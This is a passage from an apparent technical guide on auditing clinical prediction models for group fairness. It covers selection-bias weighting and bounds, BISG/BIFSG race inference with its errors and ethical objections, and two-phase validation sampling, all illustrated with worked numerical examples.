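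The second condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of person has some chance of being in the sample. If no mild cases reached the hospital, the audit would show 90% whatever the weights, because the sample would contain no mild cases to give extra weight to.

Very small chances of entering the sample also make the weighted rate unreliable. If 10 of the 1,000 mild cases reached the hospital, each would need a weight of 100, and one more flagged patient among them would raise the group's rate by 5 points. A standard approximation of the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, shows that those 1,010 cases would carry about as much information as 40 unweighted ones. In the original example, the effective sample size of the 1,250 cases is about 800. An auditor should report this figure next to the weighted rate, since a large sample can otherwise make the rate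 look more precise than it is.

### When an unrecorded factor decides who gets tested

The first condition is difficult to meet when doctors choose whom to test, because they see things that no database records. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. The training data came from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries.

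Among tested patients, the models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 42,671 patients who had received neither catheterization nor a stress test. Since these patients had no test result, they used major cardiac events over the next 30 days as the outcome. The AUROCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than random guessing.

The change of outcome could explain part of the fall. But models trained in China to recognize specific types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same outcome in the same untested patients, so the new outcome was at least partly predictable. The researchers' explanation is that doctors usually test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else, such as symptoms, worries them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model can learn that pattern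 even though it is wrong for everyone else.

The researchers tried weighting in a simulation, not on the real ECGs. Whether a simulated patient was tested depended on the ECG and on a clinical sign that the model could not see. The researchers estimated each patient's chance of being tested from the ECG alone and used the resulting weights to train a model. Its AUROC among untested patients was 0.378, the same as without weights. With weights based on the true chances, which also reflected the clinical sign, the AUROC was 0.638.

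The simulation was a severe test because the ECG could not detect 70% of the cases and doctors tested 90% of patients who had the hidden sign. It also concerned training, and Schubert and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. But an auditor who weights tested patients also needs the record to contain the reasons for testing, and if the main reason is missing, the weights may change nothing. Following untested patients for a later outcome, as the study did, is a useful check that does not require knowing why doctors ordered the tests.

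### A bound for a partly known population

An auditor often knows some facts about the target population but has no individual records for it. A census, for example, gives income and education but not test results. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate how large a model's average error could be in such a population.

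They divide the causes of selection into $\tilde U$, which the auditor knows person by person in the target population, and $U^{*}$, for which the auditor knows only the mean and variance there. If $X$ is the model's inputs and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, then

$$\text{loss in the target}\le E\left[w\,\varphi\,\ell \mid S=1\right],\qquad w=\frac{p(\tilde U)}{p(\tilde U\mid S=1)},\qquad \varphi=\frac{\max_{u^{*}}p(X,Y\mid u^{*},\tilde U,S=1)}{p(X,Y\mid \tilde U,S=1)}.$$

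The factor $w$ is the usual weight based on the known variables. The factor $\varphi$ accounts for the other variables by assuming the worst case. Suppose disability affects who reaches the hospital, but the auditor does not know how it varies with income in the population. For each patient, $\varphi$ uses whichever disability status makes patients with that record most common. Because $\varphi$ can use a different status for each patient, the bound is deliberately pessimistic and never lower than the result of weighting on the known variables alone.

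The bound assumes that selection depends only on the variables in $\tilde U$ and $U^{*}$, that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the sample, and that the loss is never negative. The first two assumptions are much the same as the conditions for weighting, but the auditor does not need individual-level data on $U^{*}$ in the target population. The sample must still contain those variables, and a statistical procedure then identifies which of them affected selection. An entirely unrecorded cause of selection, like the hidden sign in the ECG simulation, would invalidate the bound too.

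Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us. They simulated selection into a hospital's records, so they knew the true loss, and chose 30 prediction tasks in which selection made a clear difference. The method's bound was at least as high as the true loss in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the next best method, weighting on the known variables alone.

That comparison favors cautious estimates over accurate ones. The bound was 0.06 too high on average, and at least 0.17 too high in 5% of cases, on a scale where a model that gives every patient a 50% risk scores 0.69. Simple weighting was only 0.01 too low on average. A hospital might therefore prefer the weights if it wants the best single estimate, or the bound if it wants to avoid underestimating the model's error.

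They also tried a real case, training models on MIMIC-IV and treating All of Us as the target population. MIMIC-IV is a public dataset that many researchers use to train medical models, and it covers more than 200,000 emergency patients at one Boston hospital. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the true loss and did better than the other methods. They could not check the bound for deaths in the hospital because All of Us lacked the data. The check therefore covered only two tasks, and All of Us is an imperfect stand-in for the country, since it relies on volunteers and 80% of them come from groups that research has underrepresented.

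The method's main limitation for a fairness audit is that it bounds the overall loss, not the gap between groups. Liu and colleagues name bounds for subgroups as future work. An auditor would need both an upper and a lower bound for each group, because upper bounds alone would not show which group is worse off. If the upper bounds were 0.50 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 0, the real losses could be 0.30 and 0.45, with group 0 worse off. Even with both bounds, the range for the gap could be very wide. Bounding the true positive rate would be harder still, because the auditor would have to know how the selection variables are distributed among people with the disease.

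### Whether the gap comes from the sample or the model

An audit sample can also make an unfair model look fair. Pfohl and colleagues worked out what happens when the best possible predictor that uses each patient's group as an input is trained on a selected sample.

| Selection depends on | Calibration in the full population |
|---|---|
| The model's inputs or the group | Correct for every group |
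| The outcome only | Wrong, but equally so for every group at a given score |
| The outcome together with the inputs or the group | Possibly wrong by different amounts in different groups |

In one of their simulations, the sample included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but 50% of those with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Among people whose real risk was 30%, those in the sample would have the outcome 21% of the time in the first group and 12% in the second. A model trained on the sample would predict those lower risks, and it would appear perfectly calibrated for both groups in an audit on the same sample.

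Pfohl and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a difference in the mix of patients explains a gap. The auditor picks a variable that might explain it, weights the data so that the variable has the same distribution in both sets of patients, and compares the metric again. They mainly compare each group with the whole population, which avoids extreme weights, but the example here compares two groups because that is easier to follow. In the worked example, the auditor would weight group 0's cases so that a fifth were mild. Group 0's rate would rise from 70% to 82%, the same as group 1's, so severity explains the whole gap. In the version where the model was worse for group 1, the weighted rates would be 82% for group 0 and 72% for group 1, which reveals the hidden 10-point gap.

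This test needs no outside data, unlike inverse probability weighting, because it only checks whether similar patients get similar results. It can't recover the real rate of 70% or show whether the mix differs because of who reached the hospital or because the groups really differ in health, so the auditor still has to find out how patients entered the data.

The test can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a model trained mostly on severe cases misses half of the mild ones, and group 1 really does have more mild cases. Weighting by severity would make the gap disappear, even though the model misses more of group 1's patients and a better-trained model might have found them. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this problem with poorly fitted models and recommend reporting the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

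## Estimating group membership from names and addresses

If an organization has no usable race data for most people, an auditor can estimate each person's race from their name and address. US lenders rely on such estimates for credit cards and car loans, because the law generally bars them from asking applicants about race. Estimates that give fairly accurate group sizes can still distort the gap measured between groups, because names and addresses are also related to income, access to care and other things that affect a model's errors.

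### Combining a surname with a neighborhood

The most common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for where the person lives. For surname $S$, area $G$ and group $a$,

$$P(A=a\mid S,G)=\frac{P(A=a\mid S)\,P(G\mid A=a)}{\sum_k P(A=k\mid S)\,P(G\mid A=k)}.$$

Suppose half the people with a surname belong to group 1 and half to group 0. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 members of group 1 live in this person's neighborhood, compared with 1 in every 10,000 members of group 0. The probability that the person belongs to group 1 is

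$$\frac{0.5\times3}{0.5\times3+0.5\times1}=75\%.$$

If group 1 is a tenth of the national population, it makes up a quarter of this neighborhood, not three quarters.

BIFSG adds first names by multiplying each term by $P(F\mid A=a)$, the share of group $a$ with first name $F$. If this person's first name is twice as common in group 0 as in group 1, the probability that they belong to group 1 falls from 75% to 60%.

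Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, give the inputs for a person named Michael Smith in one small census area. Putting them through the formula gives these probabilities:

| Group | From the surname alone | From both names and the area |
|---|---|---|
| White | 71% | 87% |
| Black | 23% | 0.4% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1% | 11% |

The area accounts for most of the change. An American Indian or Alaska Native person is about 17 times as likely to live there as a White person, and a White person is about 39 times as likely to live there as a Black person.

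Multiplying the terms is valid only if the clues are independent within each group: $P(G\mid A,S)=P(G\mid A)$ and $P(F\mid A,S,G)=P(F\mid A)$. Among Asian Americans, for example, surname would have to be unrelated to where someone lives, which is unlikely if people of Vietnamese and Japanese descent tend to live in different places. Cheng and colleagues note that real data often violate both conditions.

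Cheng and colleagues took surnames from the 2010 census, first names from mortgage applications, and area data from surveys between 2014 and 2018. The name tables list only common names, which leaves out more of the names found in minority groups. They also combine Asians and Pacific Islanders and have no Middle Eastern category, so auditors can't use standard BIFSG to study these groups separately.

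### Assigning a group or weighting by probability

Many auditors assign each person to their most likely group, and often drop anyone whose highest probability is below a threshold such as 80%. The alternative is to count each person in every group, weighted by their probability of belonging to it. Someone with a 75% probability of belonging to group 1 then counts as 0.75 of a person in group 1 and 0.25 of a person in group 0.

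*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches using an imaginary lender. A rich neighborhood has 70 applicants from group 0 and 30 from group 1, and a poor one has 30 from group 0 and 70 from group 1. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The table shows how far group 0's approval rate exceeds group 1's under two lending policies.

| Lending policy | Real gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
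|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 in the rich neighborhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Assigning each applicant to the most likely group puts everyone in the rich neighborhood in group 0 and everyone in the poor one in group 1, so the audit compares neighborhoods instead of groups. Weighting gives the exact result for the first policy because all applicants in a neighborhood have the same chance of approval. It fails for the second policy because the lender treats the two groups differently within each neighborhood.

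### The bias of a weighted estimate

Chen and colleagues derive the size of that error. Let $Z$ be the name and address information, and call people with the same $Z$ a cell. Let $\pi=P(A=1\mid Z)$ be the probability of belonging to group 1, and let $I$ be 1 for its real members and 0 for everyone else. In a large sample, the weighted and real positive prediction rates for group 1 are

$$\hat\mu_1=\frac{E[\pi\hat Y]}{P(A=1)},\qquad \mu_1=\frac{E[I\hat Y]}{P(A=1)}.$$

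Within a cell, the average of $I\hat Y$ is $\pi E[\hat Y\mid Z]+\mathrm{Cov}(I,\hat Y\mid Z)$. The weighted estimate includes the first term and omits the covariance, which measures whether members of group 1 get more or fewer flags than others in the same cell. Averaging over cells gives

$$\hat\mu_1-\mu_1=-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(I,\hat Y\mid Z)]}{P(A=1)}.$$

Weighting people by their group probabilities can hide a real gap. Suppose a cell contains 100 people with the same surname and neighborhood, 50 in each group. The model flags 20 members of group 1 (40%) and 30 members of group 0 (60%). Everyone has a 50% probability of belonging to each group, so both weighted rates are 50% and the 20-point gap disappears. The covariance for group 1 is $0.20-0.5\times0.5=-0.05$, and the formula gives a bias of $0.05/0.5$, or 10 points, which is the difference between the weighted rate of 50% and the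 true rate of 40%.

Weighting therefore understates a gap if the group that does worse overall also tends to do worse within cells. If that group tends to do better within cells, as in the second lending policy, weighting overstates the gap and can reverse it. If the lender approved 95% of group 1 in the rich neighborhood and 45% in the poor one, and treated group 0 as before, group 1's true approval rate would be 5 points higher than group 0's, but its weighted rate would be 16 points lower.

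The weighted positive prediction rate is correct, however, if $Z$ includes all the model's inputs as well as the name and address, because everyone in a cell then gets the same prediction and the covariance is zero. The auditor would need good estimates of group membership given all those inputs. The true positive rate could still be wrong, because people in the same cell can have different outcomes.

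Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicant's self-reported race. The public data omit surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning each applicant to a single group exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting applicants by their group probabilities understated them.

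The exaggeration arose because the Black and Hispanic applicants who were assigned to their own group mostly lived in tracts where that group predominated, and applicants in those tracts had lower approval rates than members of the same group living elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse. The lower threshold did better only because two opposite errors partly canceled, so an auditor can't rely on it elsewhere. Names would have made the estimates more accurate, but BISG also tended to exaggerate in other mortgage research.

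These errors can have legal consequences. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in an investigation of car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Critics attacked the method, partly because it seemed to overstate disparities.

### Recovering a gap by comparing surnames

*Estimating Racial Disparities when Race is Not Observed* (2023) replaces the assumption behind weighting with the assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share other recorded characteristics. An analyst can then estimate racial disparities by comparing the outcomes of people with different surnames.

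Suppose a neighborhood has two equally common surnames. Ninety percent of the people with one name belong to group 1, compared with 10% of those with the other, and the model flags 42% and 58% of them respectively. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the groups' real rates, then

$$0.9r_1+0.1r_0=0.42,\qquad 0.1r_1+0.9r_0=0.58.$$

The solution is 40% for group 1 and 60% for group 0, a gap of 20 points. Weighting the same data by probability gives a gap of only 12.8 points.

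The assumption can fail if a surname also indicates something else that matters, such as which Asian community a person belongs to. It also fails if people treat a patient differently because of the name. Suppose the model flags 48% of group 1 and 58% of group 0 among people with the first surname, and 52% and 62% among people with the second. The real gap between the groups is then 13.2 points, but solving the two equations gives 15, and weighting gives 9.6.

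Here the two wrong estimates lie on either side of the right one. This happens whenever group 1 does worse than group 0 among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to group 1, and people with a higher probability do worse within each group. An auditor without self-reported race cannot confirm either condition, but both are easier to defend than the assumption that one of these differences is exactly zero.

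Bounds like these are useful to government agencies, many of which have no data on race. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, cite research by Elzayn and colleagues, who used estimated probabilities to bound the real racial disparity in US tax audits instead of treating a single estimate as the truth.

### True positive rates and other error metrics

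The formula from Chen and colleagues applies to the average of one variable across a whole group, so it covers the positive prediction rate but not the true positive rate, which also depends on who has the outcome. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) extends the formula to any metric that measures what share of a given set of patients meets a further condition. For the true positive rate, the set is patients with the outcome, and the condition is that the model flagged them.

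The bias then depends on two unknown quantities, which the paper calls sensitivity parameters. For the true positive rate, $\varepsilon_F$ is the average probability of belonging to group 1 among flagged patients with the outcome, minus group 1's real share of those patients. The other parameter, $\varepsilon_M$, is the same difference among missed patients with the outcome. If $t$ is the true positive rate for all patients and $\hat t_1$ is the weighted rate for group 1, then

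$$\hat t_1-t_1=\frac{(1-\hat t_1)\,t\,\varepsilon_F-\hat t_1(1-t)\,\varepsilon_M}{P(A=1\mid Y=1)}.$$

Of the 20,000 patients with the outcome in the worked example, 1,000 are in group 1, which has a true positive rate of 70%. Suppose names and addresses give the average probabilities below.

| Patients with the outcome | Number | Group 1's real share | Average probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
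| Flagged | 15,900 | 4.4% | 4.6% | +0.2 points |
| Missed | 4,100 | 7.3% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |

The weighted true positive rate for group 1 is $731/998$, or 73.3%. The formula gives the bias:

$$\frac{0.267\times0.795\times0.0020+0.733\times0.205\times0.0082}{0.05}=0.033.$$

Subtracting 3.3 points gives the real rate of 70%. Without the correction, the 10-point gap between the groups would appear to be 6.5 points. Errors of less than one point have this much effect because group 1 makes up only 5% of the patients with the outcome. If the probabilities had been too high by the same proportion for flagged and missed patients, the errors would have canceled out.

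The correction procedure in the preprint has the wrong sign. The preprint defines bias as the estimate minus the truth, so the bias should be subtracted, but the procedure adds it. In this example, adding the bias would give 76.6%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate. The mistake doesn't change the range of corrected rates if the auditor tries errors of equal size in both directions for both parameters, because that range is symmetric around the weighted rate.

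In a real audit, nobody knows $\varepsilon_F$ and $\varepsilon_M$, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of corrected rates. The auditor also needs to know group 1's share of the patients with the outcome, and can sometimes get it from published disease rates.

They also derive a simpler upper limit on the bias that requires only the weighted rate and the ratio of the group's estimated size to its real size among patients with the outcome. It is valid if the probabilities are too high for both flagged and missed patients, or too low for both. In the worked example they are too high for one and too low for the other, so the errors nearly cancel and the estimated size is almost right. The formula would give a limit of about 0.4 points, but the real bias is 3.3. Even when BISG gives the right number of people in a group, an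 auditor therefore cannot assume that it gives the right error rate.

### The osteoporosis case study

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a model based on SCORE, a tool that helps select patients for osteoporosis testing. They used insurance claims for women in Medicare, and the model predicted an osteoporosis diagnosis within six months of a fracture. They estimated false positive and false negative rates on a test set of 100,000 patients, using BISG and a modified version of BIFSG.

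They tried several sizes of error in the group probabilities. Some were the errors observed when BISG and the modified BIFSG were applied to data on health insurance enrollees, and others were relative errors of 5%, 10% and 20%. For each size, they considered errors unrelated to the model's mistakes and, as a worst case, errors perfectly correlated with those mistakes.

When the errors were unrelated, some differences in false positive rates between the groups remained even when the errors were large. In the worst case with 20% errors, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the data no longer showed which group had the highest rate. At the error level of the modified BIFSG, bias was small in both cases.

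The researchers consider the unrelated case more realistic because they see no reason why osteoporosis should be linked to having an unusual name for one's group or living where one's group is a minority. That argument is weaker for a recorded diagnosis than for the disease itself, because a diagnosis depends on access to doctors and bone scans. This access can vary by neighborhood, and may differ between Black women in mostly White areas and Black women elsewhere. The researchers had no self-reported race data to check their assumption.

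It also had to drop two of its six groups, Asian and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women, because there were no accurate osteoporosis rates for them. In the paper's simulations, sampling error usually mattered more than bias from the probabilities at sample sizes of up to 10,000. In larger audits, the bias would matter relatively more.

### Bounds from two separate datasets

A hospital typically has predictions, outcomes, names and addresses but not race, while census data link race to names and addresses but contain no predictions. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, by Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou, proves that these two sources usually can't determine a gap between groups, however much data they contain. Among people with the same name and address information, the sources show how many belong to a given racial group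 and how many the model flagged, but not how many members of that group the model flagged.

The overlap does have limits. For each cell $z$,

$$\max\{0,\;p_z+f_z-1\}\le P(A=1,\hat Y=1\mid Z=z)\le\min\{p_z,\;f_z\},$$

where $p_z$ is the share of people in group 1 and $f_z$ is the share flagged. Suppose an audit covers two neighborhoods of 100 people each.

| Neighborhood | In group 1 | Flagged | Members of group 1 who could be flagged |
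|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 60 | 50 to 60 |
| South | 10 | 80 | 0 to 10 |

In North, only 10 people are outside group 1, so at least 50 of the 60 flagged people must belong to it. Across both neighborhoods, between 50 and 70 of group 1's 100 members are flagged. The other 70 to 90 flagged people belong to group 0, which also has 100 members. The positive prediction rate is therefore 0 to 40 points higher in group 0. Weighting gives a gap of 16 points, but the data are consistent with any gap in that range.

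The range of possible gaps narrows as names and addresses become better predictors of either the group or the prediction, and it becomes a single value if they determine one of them perfectly. If both neighborhoods were half group 1 and half flagged, the gap could be anything from −100 to 100 points.

The true positive rate is harder to bound because the census data do not show which members of a group have the outcome. If 20 people in North have the outcome, between 10 and 20 of them could belong to group 1, so even the denominator is uncertain. Kallus, Mao and Zhou give formulas for the exact bounds when there are two groups. With more groups or extra assumptions, the auditor has to calculate the bounds by solving an optimization problem.

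They tried the method on mortgage lending and on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. For lending, using location and income as clues to race gave wide bounds. Assuming that people with similar incomes had similar patterns of race and outcomes only slightly narrowed the bounds based on income. For warfarin, genetic data were much better clues and gave narrow bounds. Most hospitals could not use genetic data this way, but wide bounds can still be useful if they exclude zero.

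### Estimating group shares without labeling anyone

An auditor can calculate a group's positive prediction rate from how many of its members were flagged and how many were not, without knowing which patients they are. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and the auditor estimates that group 1 makes up 15% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others. Group 1 then has 150 flagged patients and 900 unflagged ones, so its positive prediction rate is 14.3%. The same calculation gives 9.5% for group 0.

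*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) estimates these shares with methods from quantification, a branch of machine learning. A typical method trains a classifier on people whose group is known, applies it to the flagged patients and corrects the resulting count for the classifier's error rates. This correction resembles the one for misrecorded groups and also requires error rates that hold for the patients being counted.

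Fabris and colleagues compared quantification with assigning people to groups and with weighting. They varied the data in five ways, such as using small samples and changing the population between training and testing. Quantification measured gaps in positive prediction rates more accurately than the other two. Two of the methods estimated the gap precisely even though they were poor at identifying any individual's group.

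Quantification makes the results less useful for singling people out. But the auditor still needs training data with known groups, and anyone with that data could instead train an ordinary classifier to predict each person's group. A hospital that uses quantification for privacy therefore also has to restrict access to the training data.

### Predicting race from health records

Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of predicting race and ethnicity, using the records of 5.2 million US primary care patients whose race or ethnicity was known. Standard BIFSG assigned 86.4% of patients to the recorded group, and a machine learning model trained on the same name and address probabilities assigned 88.1% correctly. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because labeling everyone White would have been right for 75% of patients.

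The machine learning model improved estimates most for small groups. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.83. But the model still missed most members of some groups. The table shows its results with a 50% threshold, after the researchers separated Asian and Pacific Islander patients.

| Group | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 72% | 83% |
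| Black | 40% | 74% |
| Pacific Islander | 7% | 65% |

An auditor who assigned groups this way would leave out 60% of Black patients and 93% of Pacific Islanders. Those included would mostly have distinctive names or live in neighborhoods where their group was common, and the audited model might perform differently for them than for those left out. Weighting at least keeps everyone in the audit.

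Adding more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, procedures, insurance and vital signs, made little difference. Sensitivity for Black patients rose from 40% to 44%, so an auditor who already has names and addresses would gain little from the rest of the record. Medical features alone predicted race less well than names and addresses alone. These results apply to structured records, but Cheng and colleagues cite other research in which computer models predicted race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99.

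Separating the groups revealed differences that standard BIFSG cannot show. BIFSG estimated an asthma diagnosis rate of 6.2% for Asians and Pacific Islanders combined, but the rate for Pacific Islanders was 13.6%, nearly twice the rate for Asians. The study relied on the race recorded by each practice, which can be wrong, and it excluded the few patients with more than one recorded race.

### Recent evidence on errors in audits

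Recent tests show that using estimated race can bias an audit in either direction. In the study of car insurance prices, it widened the measured Black-White gap by 29%. Imana and colleagues found that it understated racial differences in audits of online advertising. In these audits, a researcher targets two ads, such as ads for different jobs, at the same audience and checks whether the platform delivers them to different racial groups.

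An ad platform reports only totals, so a researcher auditing its ads has to infer race when building the audience. Imana and colleagues simulated such ads using error rates from a real population. Audits that ignored these errors missed real bias when the sample or the bias was small, but adjusting for the error rates made it detectable again. They also cite a study of Uber users in which estimates based on inferred race overstated some disparities and understated others, but could still help show which group was worse off.

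None of this evidence directly measures how BIFSG distorts a clinical model's error rates. The closest health evidence is the test on patients whose race data arrived late, where BIFSG improved estimates of the rates of six health outcomes but clearly improved estimates of the gaps between groups for only three.

### Objections to inferring race

Some people object that inferring race violates privacy, because a patient who left the question blank may not want the hospital to guess. Fabris and colleagues warn that inferred attributes could be used in ways people never agreed to. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the probabilities out of the medical record, deleting them after the audit and publishing only group results. Even with these precautions, patients still have not consented to the inference.

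Inferring race can also reinforce the idea that a name or neighborhood reveals who someone is. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that proxies may encode stereotypes, that assigning someone an identity can itself be harmful, and that fixed categories ignore people who do not fit them. Cheng and colleagues describe race as a social construct and intend their method for cases where self-reported data are missing. Weighting still relies on the same categories, but it answers part of the objection because a 75% probability describes people with similar names and addresses and does not label any one of them.

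Supporters of these methods have a weaker answer to the objection that they are inaccurate for small groups. Wastvedt and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people under BISG and 0.77 for multiracial people, compared with at least 0.93 for the four largest groups. Training on local data can help, but it requires many patients whose race is known, and those patients may differ from the rest. For these small groups, an auditor should usually report that the data cannot support an estimate.

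The main argument for proxies is that without them there may be no audit. Without some estimate of race, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have had little way to detect discrimination in car loans, though critics called its use of BISG "junk science". Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, notes that governments increasingly expect organizations to look for bias in their AI systems and address it. An organization that refuses to estimate race may protect some people's privacy while leaving a harmful model in use.

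That argument is much stronger for a car lender than for a hospital, which can ask patients their race. A hospital with blank race fields could reasonably use BIFSG to decide where to look first, then ask a sample of patients before drawing conclusions about the model.

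## Collecting a validation sample and linking to better records

An auditor who corrects, weights or bounds a gap using only existing records has to rely on assumptions that can't be tested with those records. The auditor can replace many of these assumptions with new data by asking some patients directly or linking their records to a source that already has their answers. *Estimating Racial Disparities when Race is Not Observed* presents a way to work without self-reported race, but still recommends a small survey because "there is no substitute for a high-quality random sample" of people whose race the analyst can observe.

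### The two-phase design

In a two-phase design, the auditor uses the recorded group for every patient and asks a chosen subset, called the validation sample, which group they identify with.

1. Divide the patients into strata by recorded group, outcome and prediction, and treat blank fields as a recorded group of their own.
2. Decide how many people to ask in each stratum, taking a larger share of small groups and blank fields, and pick them at random within the stratum.
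3. Ask everyone the same question.
4. Weight each answer by one divided by that person's chance of selection.
5. Combine the weighted answers with the data on everyone else.

Stratifying the validation sample by outcome and prediction lets the auditor measure error rates separately for flagged and missed patients. The auditor can then check the attenuation formula's assumption that the two rates are the same.

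### How many people to ask

Suppose the auditor expects about 75% of the people recorded in group 1 to belong there, and wants to estimate that share to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.75\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx288.$$

If the recorded group has only 937 people, as in the worked example, a sample of about 220 is enough because it covers much of the group. To reach the same precision for flagged and missed patients separately, the auditor would need about 340.

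A random sample of all patients would need to be much larger. If group 1 makes up 5% of the records, the auditor would have to ask 5,760 people to reach 288 of its recorded members, and at 1% the number rises to 28,800. Nearly all of the extra interviews would be with people recorded in the largest group.

### Weighting the answers

In the worked example, 20,000 patients have the outcome, and the actual true positive rates are 70% in group 1 and 80% in group 0. Because some patients' groups are misrecorded, the measured gap is 7.4 points instead of 10. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 of these patients which group they belong to and gets the answers below.

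| Recorded group and prediction | Patients | Asked | Named group 1 | Weight | Estimated members of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, flagged | 679 | 80 | 58 | 8.5 | 492 |
| Group 1, missed | 258 | 70 | 58 | 3.7 | 214 |
| Group 0, flagged | 15,221 | 480 | 6 | 31.7 | 190 |
| Group 0, missed | 3,842 | 370 | 8 | 10.4 | 83 |

The estimates add up to about 683 flagged and 297 missed members of group 1, for a true positive rate of 69.7%. The same weights give 80.0% for group 0, so the estimated gap is 10.3 points. Without weights, the rate for group 1 would be 64 out of 130, or 49%, because the auditor deliberately asked a larger share of the missed patients.

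The 95% margin of error for group 1's rate is about 7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 50 members of group 1, giving a margin of about 13 points. A simple random sample would need about 3,200 people to match the stratified design.

Of the 1,000 interviews, 850 are with people recorded in group 0, only 14 of whom turn out to belong to group 1. The auditor could instead interview all 937 people recorded in group 1, find about 709 real members, and get a margin of only 3.4 points. But that estimate would be right only if the model flags mislabeled members of group 1 at the same rate as correctly labeled ones. It probably doesn't if the mislabeled members are mostly patients who rarely see a doctor. Including people recorded in group 0 gives a wider interval but avoids this assumption.

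Auditors can use names and addresses to estimate each person's probability of belonging to group 1, and so find missing members with fewer interviews. Suppose that the tenth of recorded group 0 with the highest estimated probability contains 70% of the missing members. Sampling that tenth more heavily would give the same precision with about 650 interviews. Poor estimates would waste interviews but would not bias the result, because they only affect whom the auditor interviews, and the weights account for that.

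Interviewing a few patients can also greatly narrow the bounds that result from blank fields. In the earlier example with 5,000 patients, the gap could be between 0.2 and 12.4 points because 200 patients had blank fields. Suppose the auditor asks 40 of the 120 flagged patients with blanks and 40 of the 80 missed ones which group they belong to, and finds that 8 of the flagged patients and 16 of the missed ones are in group 1. The estimated gap is then 6.6 points, and the blanks add only about 1 point of uncertainty either way.

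### Asking the question and handling non-response

Cowden and colleagues provide a practical model for the interviews. They tested their questions on 20 families, then had three trained surveyors read the questions aloud to caregivers and older patients. They provided information sheets in five languages and used video interpreters for other languages. Caregivers of 561 of 601 patients (93%) completed the survey without being paid.

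An auditor using this design should draw names at random and then try to reach those particular people. The surveyors instead recruited a convenience sample of whichever families they could reach at the four sites, so nobody knows each family's chance of selection and the answers can't be properly weighted.

Even a carefully worded question won't suit everyone. Cowden and colleagues cite a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which only 49% of US residents felt the 2020 census questions reflected their identity "very well". The auditor should therefore let people give several answers in their own words, and separately decide how those answers map to the categories in the record. Some people will also answer differently if asked again a few years later, so it is worth re-asking a small number of participants to see how stable the reference is.

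A survey by mail or text message would probably get fewer answers than one in person. If 60% of people respond, the auditor has to contact 480 people to get 288 answers. Non-response can also bias the sample, because people who leave a race field blank may also be the ones who ignore a survey about race.

Suppose the auditor contacts 100 people with blank fields and 60 answer, of whom 15 belong to group 1. The usual remedy is to increase the weights of the 60 so that they also represent the other 40, which gives a share of 25% but assumes that the 40 are like the 60. A better remedy is to pick 20 of the 40 at random and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls, an interpreter or a different interviewer. If all 20 answer and 8 of them belong to group 1, the estimate rises to 31%. If none of the 20 can be reached, the share among the original 100 could be anything from 15% to 55%.

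Who asks the question may also matter. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a study in which 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving their race or ethnicity to a clerk, and they suggest bringing in a doctor or nurse when that happens.

When a model predicts death, its true positive rate is calculated from patients who died, and they can't answer a later survey. A hospital can avoid this problem by asking a random sample of patients for their demographic information at the time of the prediction. For patients who have already died, it has to ask relatives or link to another record.

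### Choosing the sample in waves

The best number of interviews for each stratum depends on error rates that the auditor doesn't know yet. A standard rule called Neyman allocation divides $n$ interviews among strata in proportion to size and variability:

$$n_s=n\,\frac{N_s\sigma_s}{\sum_r N_r\sigma_r}.$$

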